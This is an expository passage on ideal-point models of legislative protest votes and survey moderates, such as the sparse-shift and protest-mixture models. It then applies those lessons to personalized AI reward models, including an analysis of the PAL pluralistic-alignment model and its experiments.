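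The main exception is the 58th Congress of 1903–1904, where the standard and corrected scores for the majority party correlated at only 0.80. Six or seven Republicans account for much of the difference. The standard model ranks Edward Vreeland of New York as the 95th most conservative member, while the protest model ranks him second. Joseph Cannon had just become Speaker and was taking unusual control of committees and debate, so these members may have been protesting against him. Francis Cushman, one of the group, did criticize Cannon openly. But Vreeland and Joseph Fordney later became Cannon's allies and stayed out of the 1910 revolt against him. The model detects votes by these two that do not fit, but protest is a much less certain explanation for them.

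Fowler and Lewis acknowledge that the 90 percent rule is arbitrary. It also means that no more than a tenth of the majority can protest on one roll call. They report no substantial differences for thresholds between 70 and 95 percent. Letting minority-party members protest as well barely changed the scores for the 117th Congress.

### Exceptions for single votes

Seo and colleagues attach the exception to the vote instead of the member or the roll call. They start from the standard formula, Φ(a + bx), and add a shift g that can differ for every legislator on every roll call:

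P(yea) = Φ(a + bx + g).

For most votes g is zero. A large negative g makes a nay likely even when the member's position strongly predicts a yea, so the vote no longer moves the member's estimated position toward the other party. g can also be positive, and members of either party can have a nonzero g.

If every vote could have its own unpenalized shift, the model could fit any record perfectly and learn nothing about positions. Seo and colleagues therefore apply a fixed penalty to each nonzero shift, whatever its size. With their recommended penalty, a vote that does not yet have a shift gets one only if the model gives the vote a probability below about 0.4 percent. A surprising vote with a probability of 5 percent still counts fully in the estimate.

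They tested the method on simulated votes based on the 112th Congress, with 395 legislators and 1,455 bills. They picked four of the most liberal Democrats and reversed up to 80 of each one's votes, choosing bills with high discrimination, where a reversal most distorts the estimated position. At 80 reversals, the standard model placed all four more than 0.6 units too close to the center, while the sparse-shift model kept the errors within 0.2 units in either direction. With no votes reversed, the two models gave nearly the same positions.

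The form of the penalty mattered a great deal. A version that penalized the total size of the shifts, instead of their number, did about as badly as the standard model. A penalty on size pulls every shift back toward zero, so each reversed vote keeps some of its influence, and the combined influence of 80 such votes adds up. When the penalty depends only on the number of shifts, a large shift is penalized no more than a small one, so the model can remove a reversed vote's influence almost completely.

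This test favored the method, because the votes came from the standard model except for the reversals, and the protesters' true positions were extreme by design. It shows that the method can recover an extreme position hidden by exceptions, but not that the exceptions in a real legislature are protests.

### When shifts leave the positions identified

Seo and colleagues prove that the positions are identified, up to a mirror image, if the shifts are confined to a minority of members and a minority of roll calls, even though the model has more possible shifts than votes to estimate them from. With n members and m roll calls, at most n/2 − 1 members may have any shifted vote, and at most m/2 − 1 roll calls may contain one. The ideal points must also have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

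The proof compares two explanations that give every possible set of votes the same probability. Each leaves more than half the roll calls free of shifts, so at least two roll calls have no shifts in either explanation. The ordinary formula applies to those roll calls and, together with the mean and variance, fixes every member's position except for the direction of the line. Each remaining roll call has at least two members with no shift in either explanation. Their known positions fix its a and b, much as two points determine a straight line.

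The theorem concerns the probabilities of votes, but analysts observe only the votes themselves. Each member votes once on each roll call, and analysts cannot tell from a single nay whether its probability was 0.1 percent or 90 percent. They can therefore identify the positions but only guess at any particular shift. The theorem also requires that fewer than half the members have exceptions. Its guarantee would not apply in a chamber where most members protested at least once, even if protests were a tiny share of all votes.

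Applied to the 116th House, the method moved Ocasio-Cortez from the 0.475 quantile to the 0.032 quantile, where zero is the most liberal member and one the most conservative. That was the largest change for anyone in that House. The corrections to other members went in both directions:

| Member | House | Standard model | With sparse shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 116th | 0.475 | 0.032 |
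| Rashida Tlaib | 116th | 0.439 | 0.045 |
| Ilhan Omar | 116th | 0.430 | 0.020 |
| Ayanna Pressley | 116th | 0.405 | 0.043 |
| Pramila Jayapal | 116th | 0.245 | 0.002 |
| Matt Gaetz | 116th | 0.696 | 0.926 |
| Thomas Massie | 116th | 0.755 | 0.989 |
| Cori Bush | 117th | 0.486 | 0.005 |

The method also produces a list of suspected protest votes, which Seo and colleagues checked against the 13 roll calls on Lewis's list. It flagged nine of them, including spending bills for defense and homeland security, on which members with estimated positions similar to the Squad's almost all voted yea. On the other four, enough other members had also voted against expectation that the Squad's nays did not stand out. The method is therefore better at detecting dissent when few other members vote unexpectedly.

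### Why extra dimensions do not solve the problem

Fowler and Lewis tested a simpler explanation for all these votes, which is that the House has a second axis. The Squad might agree with Republicans on something that the left-right line leaves out. Fowler and Lewis accept that this is possible in principle, but when they fitted standard models with more and more dimensions, the scores on the main axis did not move toward their corrected scores, and no weighted combination of the axes reproduced the correction.

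The *Online Appendix* to the graded unfolding study reports a similar result with two dimensions. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery still found the Squad among moderate Democrats on the main axis of the standard model. A two-dimensional version of NOMINATE put the Squad on the far left in the 116th House, but only by crowding most members against the edge of the map. In the 115th House, it placed several hard-line Republicans among the moderates.

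They also tested for the opposite error, in which an unfolding model mistakes a real second dimension for votes of the ends against the middle. When they simulated votes from two ordinary dimensions, the graded unfolding model recovered the first and ignored the second. They allow that the model could still make this error if party loyalty were a separate dimension and declined toward the extremes. This exception matters because protest votes call party loyalty into question. Fowler and Lewis describe their model as resembling a two-dimensional one whose second dimension can capture only protest. The tests are evidence against adding unrestricted dimensions, but not against modeling loyalty as a separate trait.

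Seo and colleagues extended sparse shifts to two dimensions and found smaller corrections than in one dimension. The model can fit some odd votes by moving a member along the second axis instead of adding corrections, but that axis then reflects protest votes as well as genuine issues.

### Are these votes sincere?

The models agree about the Squad's positions while disagreeing about what the Squad was doing:

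| Model | What an unexpected nay means | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Graded unfolding | The proposal is too far from the member, on either side | One per roll call |
| Probit unfolding | The member prefers a more extreme policy to the proposal | Two per roll call |
| Protest mixture | The member prefers the proposal but protests | One per majority-party member |
| Sparse shifts | Something outside the model moved this vote | One per exception |

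Fowler and Lewis treat the votes as insincere by definition. They take no firm position on the motive, which might be frustration with a timid bill or a wish to spurn the leadership. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery think many of these members are expressing whether they approve of the bill rather than comparing it with the status quo, so a liberal who finds it far too weak votes against it.

Members may also vote against a bill to bargain for another one. In November 2021 all six members of the Squad voted against the bipartisan infrastructure bill. Seo and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep leverage for a larger bill on childcare, health care and climate. A member who bargains this way may vote nay even though they prefer the infrastructure bill to nothing. That vote is insincere as a judgment on the bill, but it still serves the member's ideological goal of passing the larger one.

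Protesters usually run little risk of defeating a bill they want. Fowler and Lewis estimate that protests changed the result of only two House votes in the whole period. The risk was greater for a Capitol security bill that passed by 213 to 212 in May 2021, when three members of the Squad voted nay and the other three voted "present". Voting nay at that margin was a serious risk for any member who wanted the bill to pass, which makes sincere opposition more plausible. The "present" votes do not affect the scores, because the standard model ignores abstentions.

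Another theory is that extreme members rebel to advertise their views to voters. Fowler and Lewis found no evidence that voters reward protest itself, and members who protested more seemed to raise less money than others with the same ideology. This weakens the theory, though members may believe that protest helps them, or care more about activists than about total votes.

An unfolding model uses a surprising nay as evidence to place an extreme member farther out. The protest mixture and sparse shifts give the nay less weight or remove it, and rely on the member's other votes. Removing it wastes information if it expressed an extreme view, but keeping it makes an ordinary member look extreme if it was aimed at the Speaker, as some votes in 1903 may have been. Removal is also risky for people whose unusual choices are genuine, because a rare conviction and a protest can look the same in the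 data.

### Choosing between models with outside evidence

Roll calls cannot settle this dispute, because the models explain the same nay votes equally well in different ways. Moving the Squad to the left does not show that a model is right either. Researchers already thought these members belonged there before they built the corrections, and a method designed to fix a known error will usually fix it.

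Fowler and Lewis therefore compared their scores with estimates of ideology based on campaign donations rather than roll calls. They looked only at the majority party in each Congress, since almost any measure can separate Democrats from Republicans. In 20 of the 21 Congresses with data, the donation scores correlated more strongly with the corrected scores than with the standard ones. The pattern began well before the Squad entered Congress, so it does not depend on the cases that inspired the model.

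The same comparison favors unfolding over the standard model, but less consistently. Both kinds of score were available for ten Congresses, from the 107th to the 116th. The graded unfolding scores correlated more strongly with donations than the standard scores did in seven of them, and the protest model's scores correlated more strongly than the unfolding scores did in seven. The second result is modest support for a personal protest rate over a curve that all members share. With only ten Congresses, a seven-to-three split could easily arise by chance.

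Donations are also an imperfect standard. Donors respond to speeches and reputations as well as to policy, and a public protest may attract donors from the party's wing. The two sets of scores would then agree partly because both reflect the member's image. Earlier researchers took the weak correlation between donations and votes within each party as a sign that the donation scores were poor. Fowler and Lewis's result suggests that errors in the roll call scores were part of the cause.

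For the Supreme Court, the outside evidence comes from historians. The standard model places Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson as centrists between 1949 and 1952. A version of the probit unfolding model that lets positions change over time ranks them as the two most conservative justices in 1949 and 1950. Lei and Rodriguez argue that this ranking better matches Frankfurter's reputation as the leader of the Court's conservative wing, though they note that historians find him hard to classify. They also leave open whether positions inferred from votes measure ideology in the fuller sense of a consistent set of beliefs.

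Surveys offer a more direct check, because respondents can report their own ideology. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gave 2,621 people ten statements about immigration, including some that people on either side might reject. Positions from the graded unfolding model correlated with self-reported ideology at 0.627, compared with 0.618 for the standard alternative. The gain is tiny, perhaps because responses to the more extreme statements, which only one side rejects, were already enough to locate most respondents well.

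Developers of personalized reward models could borrow any of these corrections, but results from legislatures don't show that they would work for users. A curve with a peak seems the most natural choice for ratings of single outputs. A personal protest rate would be hard to estimate from a few answers. Sparse shifts would be hard to detect because an answer stands out as an exception only when the model was almost certain of the opposite one. Models can often be that certain about senators' votes but rarely about the public's survey answers, and users' choices may be just as hard to predict as those answers.

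## Voters with mixed views who are scored as centrists

A person whose liberal and conservative answers cancel out gets a score in the middle, even if the model interprets every answer correctly. Surveys contain more such people than Congress does because the public's views on different issues are less strongly correlated than legislators' views.

Suppose a survey covers taxes, health care, abortion and immigration. On each issue it asks about a proposal well to the left, with a cutpoint at −1, and a proposal well to the right, with a cutpoint at 1. Every question has a discrimination of 2. Three respondents answer as follows:

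| Respondent | Taxes and health care | Abortion and immigration | Conservative answers | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Liberal on all four questions | Conservative on all four | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Ben | Conservative on all four | Liberal on all four | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Carla | Rejects all four proposals | Rejects all four proposals | 4 of 8 | 0 |

Rejecting a left-wing proposal counts as a conservative answer and rejecting a right-wing one as a liberal answer. When every question has the same discrimination, the estimated position depends only on the number of conservative answers, so Ana, Ben and Carla all score exactly 0, even though Ana and Ben disagree on every question and only Carla holds centrist views.

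The answers themselves do distinguish Carla from Ana and Ben. For someone at 0, each of Carla's eight answers has a probability of 0.88. Ana and Ben each gave four answers with that probability and four with a probability of 0.12. Carla's set of answers is therefore about 3,000 times as probable as either of theirs.

### Three types of respondent

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, used such patterns to estimate how many Americans in the middle are really centrists. Their mixture model assumes that each respondent belongs to one of three types, which differ in the probability of a yes to a given question:

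Ideological: P(yes) = L(b(x − c))

Non-ideological: P(yes) = q

Inattentive: P(yes) = 1/2

The first formula is the standard model, written in the same notation as the protest mixture. Each question has its own value of q, which all non-ideological respondents share. Inattentive respondents answer as if tossing a coin.

For each person, the model calculates the probability of their full set of answers under each of the three types. For the ideological type, it averages this probability over all positions on the line, because the person could be at any of them. It then multiplies each type's probability by that type's estimated share of the population. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the probability that the person belongs to that type.

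Suppose the non-ideological class consists of people like Ana, with a 90 percent chance of giving her answer to each question. If ideological positions follow a standard bell curve, the three records have these probabilities:

| Respondent | If ideological | If non-ideological | If inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.00006 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| Ben | 0.00006 | 0.00000001 | 0.004 |
| Carla | 0.17 | 0.00007 | 0.004 |

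The model correctly classifies Carla as ideological and Ana as non-ideological. It would probably classify Ben as inattentive, although he answered as deliberately as Ana did.

Fowler and colleagues applied the model to 285,485 respondents, nearly all from CCES surveys between 2012 and 2018. They estimated that 72.8 percent were ideological, 20.7 percent non-ideological and 6.5 percent inattentive. The ideological share ranged from 62 percent in 2015 to 82 percent in 2017. The public is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the estimate probably also depends on the survey questions.

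### Reasons to read the middle as centrist

Fowler and colleagues call the middle third of the ideological class moderates, since the model has no separate class for them. They reason that if one axis describes a person's answers well and the person is near its middle, their views on individual issues should be near the middle too.

One check uses a 2010 survey whose 133 policy questions included one on abolishing the minimum wage and another on raising it to $15 an hour. Moderates were much more likely than other respondents to oppose both, as expected of centrists.

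Fowler and colleagues ran another check using 2014 questions that they had not used to fit the model. They called an answer extreme if fewer than 35 percent of respondents gave it, then averaged each person's rates of extreme liberal and extreme conservative answers. Moderates had much lower averages than liberals or conservatives. This check could distinguish Carla from Ana. If supporting a proposal is the only answer that counts as extreme, Ana gives half of the extreme answers on each side, so her average is one half. A consistent liberal also averages one half, by giving all the extreme liberal answers and none of the extreme conservative ones. Carla gives no extreme answers, so her average is zero.

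Evidence from group averages is weaker. On each of 14 questions, the share of moderates giving the conservative answer fell between the shares for liberals and conservatives. For example, 94 percent of conservatives, 48 percent of moderates and 4 percent of liberals wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act. But a group split evenly between firm supporters and firm opponents of repeal would produce almost the same figure as a group of centrists.

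Even by the article's own estimates, a middle score is weak evidence of centrist views. Usually only a little over half of the people with scores near the average belong to the ideological type, and most of the rest are non-ideological.

### A line competing with a point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue in their critique, *“Moderates”*, that the model greatly overstates the ideological share. Every non-ideological respondent has the same q on a given question, so the non-ideological class can represent only one unusual combination of views and can describe Ana or Ben well, but not both.

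They explain the problem geometrically. If each respondent is a point in a space of opinions, the ideological class is a line that the model can move to fit the data. The non-ideological class is a single movable point, and the inattentive class is a fixed point. The model assigns each respondent to the closest class, and a line is close to more people than a point is, however their opinions are structured.

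To illustrate this, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 2,500 voters with two sets of opinions, which could represent economic and social views. Voters with mixed views like Ana's and Ben's occupied opposite corners of the map. The model classified voters in one corner as non-ideological and voters in the other as ideological, although a single axis described both groups equally badly. It also counted the second group as moderates because they were closest to the middle of that axis. In further simulations in their online appendix, the corner classified as non-ideological was sometimes the other one.

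The real surveys show a similar one-sidedness. In the 2016–2018 data that Fowler and colleagues tabulate, 93 percent of the non-ideological class opposed using Medicaid to pay for abortions, but only 19 percent opposed raising the minimum wage. These are the views of social conservatives who are liberal on economics. Most people with the reverse combination must have been assigned to another class.

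### Three simulated populations

In their main simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale gave respondents opinions in 15 issue areas and asked five questions about each. They created three populations of 5,000 people. In one, a person's views in different areas were unrelated. In another, ideology determined half the variation in each area, and in the last it determined all of it. They then fitted the mixture model to all 15,000 people together:

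| Simulated population | Classed as ideological | Classed as non-ideological | Classed as ideological moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views unrelated across areas | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Half the variation from ideology | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| All the variation from ideology | 94% | 6% | 18% |

By design, a third of the views in each population were moderate. Yet the model classified 44 percent of the people with no ideology as ideological moderates, about twice the rate in either of the other populations.

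A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person is conservative in 10 of the 15 areas, with no pattern to which ones, and answers all five questions in an area the same way, giving 50 conservative answers out of 75. Suppose also that every question divides the population evenly and that the non-ideological class gives each answer a probability of one half. A position on the right of the line then fits the person's answers about 70 times better than the non-ideological class does. With a discrimination of 1, the line still fits about 13 times better after averaging over all positions.

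If a person is conservative in eight areas, the non-ideological class fits their record almost four times better than the ideological class does. But the classification also depends on the size of each class, and about 86 percent of all respondents in the simulation ended up in the ideological class. This outweighs the difference in fit, so the model classifies the person as ideological, with a score near the middle.

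The error arises because answers within an area are correlated for reasons other than ideology. According to the online appendix, the model performs well with 20 areas and one question on each, but makes more errors as the number of questions per area rises. Real surveys ask several questions on the same subject. For example, three of the 14 questions in the 2016–2018 table are about abortion.

The error also occurs when opinions do not fall into separate areas. In another simulation, people's answers depended on their attitudes toward 25 social groups, such as unions, and each group mattered to a fifth of respondents. The model classified 90 percent of these people as ideological. A further simulation included a large bloc of identical libertarians. They filled the non-ideological class, and the model classified 97 percent of the people with no ideology as ideological.

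Simulations with invented populations show that the model can fail, but not how often it fails on real people. Broockman and Lauderdale also generated artificial versions of the original surveys. They kept the number of respondents, the pattern of missing answers, the popularity of each answer and the correlations between pairs of questions, but drew everyone's opinions from a single distribution with no separate types. The model's estimate of the ideological share was still nearly the same as in the real surveys, so we can't infer from the 73 percent figure how many Americans belong to a distinct ideological type.

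The low rate of extreme answers on the unused questions is still evidence that the middle contains some centrists, although a group average cannot show how many. Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Other evidence suggests that centrists are a minority. Broockman and Lauderdale cite an earlier study by Broockman, in which only 18 percent of voters, on a typical issue, supported a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter, reports a study in which Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates wanted a party that was not centrist, such as one focused on affordability or opposed to the political system. However, people who call themselves moderate do not necessarily have middle scores.

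The dispute matters in practice because both sides agree that voters with mixed views often decide elections. A party can satisfy voters like Carla with moderate policies, but those policies would not give Ana or Ben what they want on any of the four issues.

### Noise and conviction in a single survey

A conservative who gives a liberal answer about abortion may have misread the question or may firmly believe in abortion rights. The spatial model treats both the mistake and the belief as random shocks.

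One round of yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish fixed views from chance variation in how people answer. If 20 percent of conservatives give the liberal answer on abortion, they could be the same fifth of the group who would always answer this way, or every conservative could have a 20 percent chance of doing so each time. Both explanations predict the same result in a single survey.

When the survey asks the same people again, 20 percent will give the liberal answer both times if the same fifth always gives it, but only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) will if each person has an independent 20 percent chance of giving it each time.

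Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used this idea to divide opinion into three parts. A person's leaning on one question at one time is

y = bx + v + e.

The term bx is the part that ideology predicts. The person's stable deviation on that question, v, is the same each time, while the unstable deviation, e, takes a new value whenever the person answers. The ideal point x has a variance of 1 across respondents, and the three terms are independent, so their variances add up:

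total variance = b² + V + E,

where V and E are the variances of v and e.

Repeated measurement makes it possible to estimate each part:

- Answers to two different questions vary together only through ideology, with a covariance of b₁b₂. Comparing many pairs of questions gives each b.
- Answers to the same question at two times share both ideology and the stable deviation, so their covariance is b² + V. Subtracting b² gives V.
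- Whatever remains of the total variance is E.

With only one round, the middle comparison is unavailable. The data then fix V + E but not how much belongs to each.

### How much opinion is stable

Lauderdale and colleagues used a survey that Broockman had conducted in two rounds, in January and late February 2014. It asked 13 policy questions, each with a range of answers from left to right. Of the 1,137 respondents in the first round, 513 also completed the second. On average across the questions, ideology accounted for 14 percent of the variation, stable deviations for 42 percent and unstable deviations for 45 percent, after rounding. Ideology therefore accounted for only 25 percent of the stable variation (14/(14 + 42)).

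Marble and Tyler's test could not show how much of the public's unexplained opinion was stable. In the 2014 figures, a little under half of it was stable, though the proportion varied by subject. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable but hard to predict from other opinions, while answers about unions were unstable and mostly unrelated to ideology. Ideology explained 23 percent of the variation among respondents with high political knowledge and 12 percent among those with low knowledge. Instability explained 38 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second.

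The 25 percent figure depends on using one axis. Adding a second axis raised the share explained by ideology from 14 to 24 percent and left the unstable share unchanged, so ideology became about 43 percent of the stable part. Ideology's share also rose, to 20 percent, when Lauderdale and colleagues reduced each scale to three options, and the unstable share fell by the same amount. People were more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. Two survey rounds cannot distinguish noise from a change of mind, though few people are likely to have changed their minds in six weeks.

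The same three researchers later found support for the general conclusion in Britain. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2026) used repeated surveys and found that idiosyncratic opinions were widespread and significantly affected political choices. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue that researchers have overstated how unstable and incoherent the public's opinions are. Greater stability fits well with the existence of lasting personal opinions, but if opinions are also more coherent than researchers have claimed, the low estimate for ideology may be too low.

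### Positions that change with the subject

Some people depart from their usual position consistently on particular issues. In the House of 2009–2010, a standard one-dimensional model correctly classified 98 percent of all votes but only 80.0 percent of those cast by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and 83.3 percent of those cast by Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat. Paul consistently opposed foreign military involvement, unlike most Republicans, and Hill supported gun rights, unlike many Democrats. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, point out that the standard model gives both men muted positions despite their distinct views on particular issues.

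Their model gives each legislator a general position x and an adjustment z for each issue. An analysis of the bill's text estimates the share θ of the bill that concerns each issue, and these shares add up to 1. The probability of a yea is

P(yea) = L(a + b(x + z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + …)).

Suppose a legislator's general position is 0, with adjustments of −2 on defense and 1 on taxation. On a bill that is 60 percent about defense and 40 percent about taxation, the legislator votes as if their position were 0 + 0.6(−2) + 0.4(1) = −0.8.

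A legislator's general position, x, has to be fixed by convention because subtracting 1 from x and adding 1 to all of the legislator's adjustments changes no predictions. Gerrish and Blei penalize the total size of the adjustments, which favors solutions where most are zero or close to it. The general position then describes the legislator on most issues, and the adjustments describe the exceptions.

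The standard model misclassified 31 of 408 votes on a resolution praising AmeriCorps, a national service program, while the adjusted model misclassified one. These votes were among those used to fit the models, but Gerrish and Blei also report that the adjusted model better predicted held-out votes across 12 years of congressional data.

In *Multiple Ideal Points*, Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021) drop the general position. They sort votes into subjects in advance and allow each legislator a different position on each subject. Positions from a separate model for each subject would not be comparable, because each model would have its own zero, unit and direction.

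The model needs anchors, which are legislators whose positions stay fixed across subjects. Earlier methods required analysts to choose these legislators, but Moser and colleagues estimate who they are. Under their prior, the probability that a legislator has exactly the same position on any two subjects is 1/(1 + φ), where φ is a positive number. If φ is 0.25, for example, the probability is 0.8. The votes then raise or lower this probability for each legislator. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a legislator's position differs between, say, agriculture and defense.

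Ana would have a general position of 0 in Gerrish and Blei's model, with adjustments to the left on economic issues and to the right on social ones. In Moser and colleagues' model, she would have separate economic and social positions but no overall score. Carla would have no adjustments in the first model and the same central position on every subject in the second.

### Users with average vectors

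These results suggest caution about user vectors near the average in personalized reward models, though none of the studies tested such models. Suppose a user prefers short answers to coding questions and long answers to medical ones. If a model has one weight on length for all subjects, equal numbers of both kinds of choice would cancel out. The user's weight would be zero, and the model would give the short and long answers a probability of one half each. But if the true weights are −2 for code and 2 for medicine, and the answers differ by one unit of length, the user picks the preferred length 88 percent of the time.

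In a model with issue adjustments, a user whose general vector was near the average would have average tastes only if their adjustments were also small. If the model used a separate vector for each subject, developers would have to check that all of the user's vectors were near the average. In either case, the assistant could use the prompt to decide which preference to apply, instead of giving a user with mixed preferences medium-length answers to everything.

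Such models need more data from each user. Twenty choices spread over five subjects leave only four per subject, and both methods favor a common position unless the data show otherwise. A user with few answers could therefore wrongly appear average on every subject, just as shrinkage can make a user look average overall.

Adjustments by subject would still miss narrower preferences, such as a dislike of one particular phrase. Developers could look for these by showing a user the same pair of outputs more than once. If the model gives each output a probability of one half and the user picks the same one all four times, that suggests a real preference, but a user choosing at random would be that consistent one time in eight. With six identical choices, the chance falls to one in 32. The repetitions would have to be far enough apart that the user did not remember the earlier choice.

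## PAL, a reward model built on ideal points

So far, most of what this comparison implies for AI users has been inferred from politics. PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) is a reward model that uses ideal points directly, so it offers evidence about choices between AI outputs. Chen and colleagues posted it in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### Learning a distance between outputs and users

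The psychologist Coombs, whose work also led to unfolding models, proposed in 1950 that a person choosing between two options picks the one closer to their ideal point. An analyst who knows that point can also predict the person's choices between options they have never seen. Chen and colleagues note that ranking n items by pairwise comparison generally takes about n log n comparisons, but only about d log n if the items lie in a d-dimensional space with a known distance function. Ranking 1,000 outputs in 10 dimensions would then take roughly 100 comparisons instead of 10,000.

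For AI outputs, nobody knows the right way to measure distance in advance. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, but closeness between embeddings often reflects topic and wording more than opinion. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model rated a statement with nearly the same words but the opposite opinion as more similar to the original than a paraphrase that kept the opinion.

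PAL therefore learns a map f that moves embeddings into a space where distance predicts preference. Researchers call this metric learning. In the simplest case, f multiplies an embedding by a matrix A, and the squared distance between an output x and an ideal point u becomes

(x − u)ᵀAᵀA(x − u).

The matrix AᵀA sets how much each feature counts. If A triples warmth and sets wording to zero, two outputs that differ only by one unit of warmth have a squared distance of 9, while two that differ only in wording have a distance of zero. Earlier researchers, including Canal and coauthors in 2022, had learned a distance like this along with a separate ideal point for each user. PAL also allows f to be a neural network and assumes that users' ideal points have something in common.

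### Prototypes, training and new users

PAL learns a small number K of prototypes, which are typical ideal points, and places each user at a weighted average of them. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so a user might be 70 percent one prototype and 30 percent another.

PAL has two versions. In PAL-A, each user has one ideal point for all prompts. The model applies the map f to the prompt and each output together, applies the same map to the user's ideal point, and predicts that the user will choose the output nearer to that mapped point.

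In PAL-B, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into a unit vector, and the user's ideal point z is a weighted average of these vectors, using that user's weights. The map f also turns each output into a unit vector, and the score is f(output)·z. The squared distance between f(output) and z is 1 + |z|² − 2f(output)·z, so the output with the higher score is the one nearer to z. PAL-B can represent a user who wants short answers about code and long ones about medicine, if some mix of prototypes has that pattern. Chen and colleagues recommend it as the default because PAL-A took more engineering effort to train well.

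Each training example records the user, the prompt, the two outputs and the choice. Training starts from random values and repeats the same steps:

1. Take a small batch of choices by different users.
2. Compute each user's ideal point from that user's current weights.
3. Compare the distances from the ideal point to the two outputs.
4. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights together, so that chosen outputs move closer to the ideal point than rejected ones.

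In the "Tiny" models, training updates only a small network on top of the language model that supplies the embeddings, while in the "Large" models it updates both.

To place a new user, PAL keeps the map and prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights to the user's answers. With two prototypes, this requires estimating only one number. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which uses PAL as a baseline, points out that PAL stores weights only for users seen in training. A new user who has not answered anything has no weights, so Chen and colleagues suggest starting them from the average of existing users' weights.

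### Why choices are still monotone

Let a and b be the positions of two outputs in the learned space, and u the user's position. As in the roll call model, the square of u cancels, and the lead of a over b is

2u·(a − b) + |b|² − |a|².

Only the first term depends on the user. In PAL-B the rest is zero, because all outputs have length one.

The reward for a single output can still peak for users located at that output. If outputs a and b are at 2 and 1 on an axis of detail, the reward for a is 0 for a user at 2 and −9 for a user at 5, who wants much more detail. But the reward for a exceeds the reward for b by 1 for the user at 2 and by 7 for the user at 5, so the user who likes a less is more likely to choose it over b, as with the legislator at 3 and the proposal at 1.

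PAL can therefore misread a protest choice just as the standard voting model does, and it has no equivalent of unfolding curves or protest rates.

The term without u makes distances between users better determined than they are in a model that treats the user vector as weights on features. In a model of weights, developers can stretch the space and undo the effect on predictions by changing the user vectors. In PAL-A, stretching also changes |b|² − |a|², and moving the users generally cannot compensate for that. If users and outputs are spread across every dimension, only shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves all predictions the same, and none of these changes the distances between users. Those distances still depend on the assumption that reward falls with squared distance.

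### What the guarantees assume

Chen and colleagues prove two results for PAL-A with a linear map. They assume that the outputs in each comparison are random points on a sphere, that each user answers m comparisons, and that the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) lies between 0 and 1. Let N be the number of users and D the length of an embedding. For existing users judging new pairs, the average loss exceeds the lowest the model could achieve by at most about

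√((D² + KD + KN)/(Nm)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. When N is at least about D², this shrinks to roughly √(K/m). The number of answers each user must give then grows with the number of prototypes, instead of with the length of the embedding as it does without prototypes. The whole population shares the cost of learning the map, so each user's answers only have to determine that user's weights.

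That condition is hard to meet. For embeddings of 768 numbers, as in one of the paper's experiments, D² is about 590,000 users. The main text experiment trained on about 21,000 choices by ten users. With embeddings of this length, the bound would be above 5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives a reason to share structure between users, but it doesn't explain the accuracy in the experiments.

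For new users, assumed to come from the same population as the training users, the corresponding bound is about √((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m). It limits how much worse PAL does, on average over that population, than the best possible map and K prototypes under the same restriction on weights. If one user in 1,000 had tastes that no mix of prototypes could represent, getting all of that user's choices wrong would add at most 0.001 to the average loss.

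### Experiments with built-in disagreement

PAL's largest gains come from data in which the researchers decided who would disagree and about what:

| Data | Source of disagreement | Accuracy with one prototype | Accuracy with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, relabeled by length | Built in | 60.0% | 92.8% (two) |
| Pick-a-Filter images | Built in | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Simulated points in a plane | Built in | 72.2% | 91.3% (three) |
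| Reddit summaries, preprint version | Workers' own choices | 59.3% | 59.7% (five) |
| Pick-a-Pic images | Users' own choices | 71.1% | Not tested |

The Reddit data consist of pairs of machine-written summaries of posts. Chen and colleagues used a version by Li and coauthors that keeps the ten most active workers but replaces their choices with a rule under which a majority always prefers the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one. PAL-B scored 92.8 percent, slightly above the 91.1 percent of P-DPO, Li and coauthors' personalized method, which used a much larger language model.

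The difference was greater for new users. Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70 percent of them to prefer long summaries and the rest short ones, and relabeled their choices to match. After ten answers from each, PAL-B predicted 91.6 percent of their other choices. P-DPO predicted only about 55 percent because it treats all new users alike. PAL-A's accuracy fell from 90.0 percent for existing users to 73.4 percent for new ones, and 100 answers raised it only to 74.4 percent.

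This is an easy test of personalization. Anyone who knew a worker's group could predict the labels by counting words, and a single answer would reveal the group. Every new user also belonged to one of the two groups the model had trained on. With only two prototypes, one number describes each user, even though the learned space has 512 dimensions. The experiment shows that PAL can find one strong shared axis and quickly place people on it.

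For Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues divided 234 users of an image generator into two equal groups. In one group, they tinted the chosen image blue or the rejected one red, and in the other they did the reverse. The 95.2 percent figure is for the setting with the most tinted pairs. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also tested the model on untinted pairs. Its accuracy stayed above the roughly 65 percent of an untrained baseline, so it had not learned only about color.

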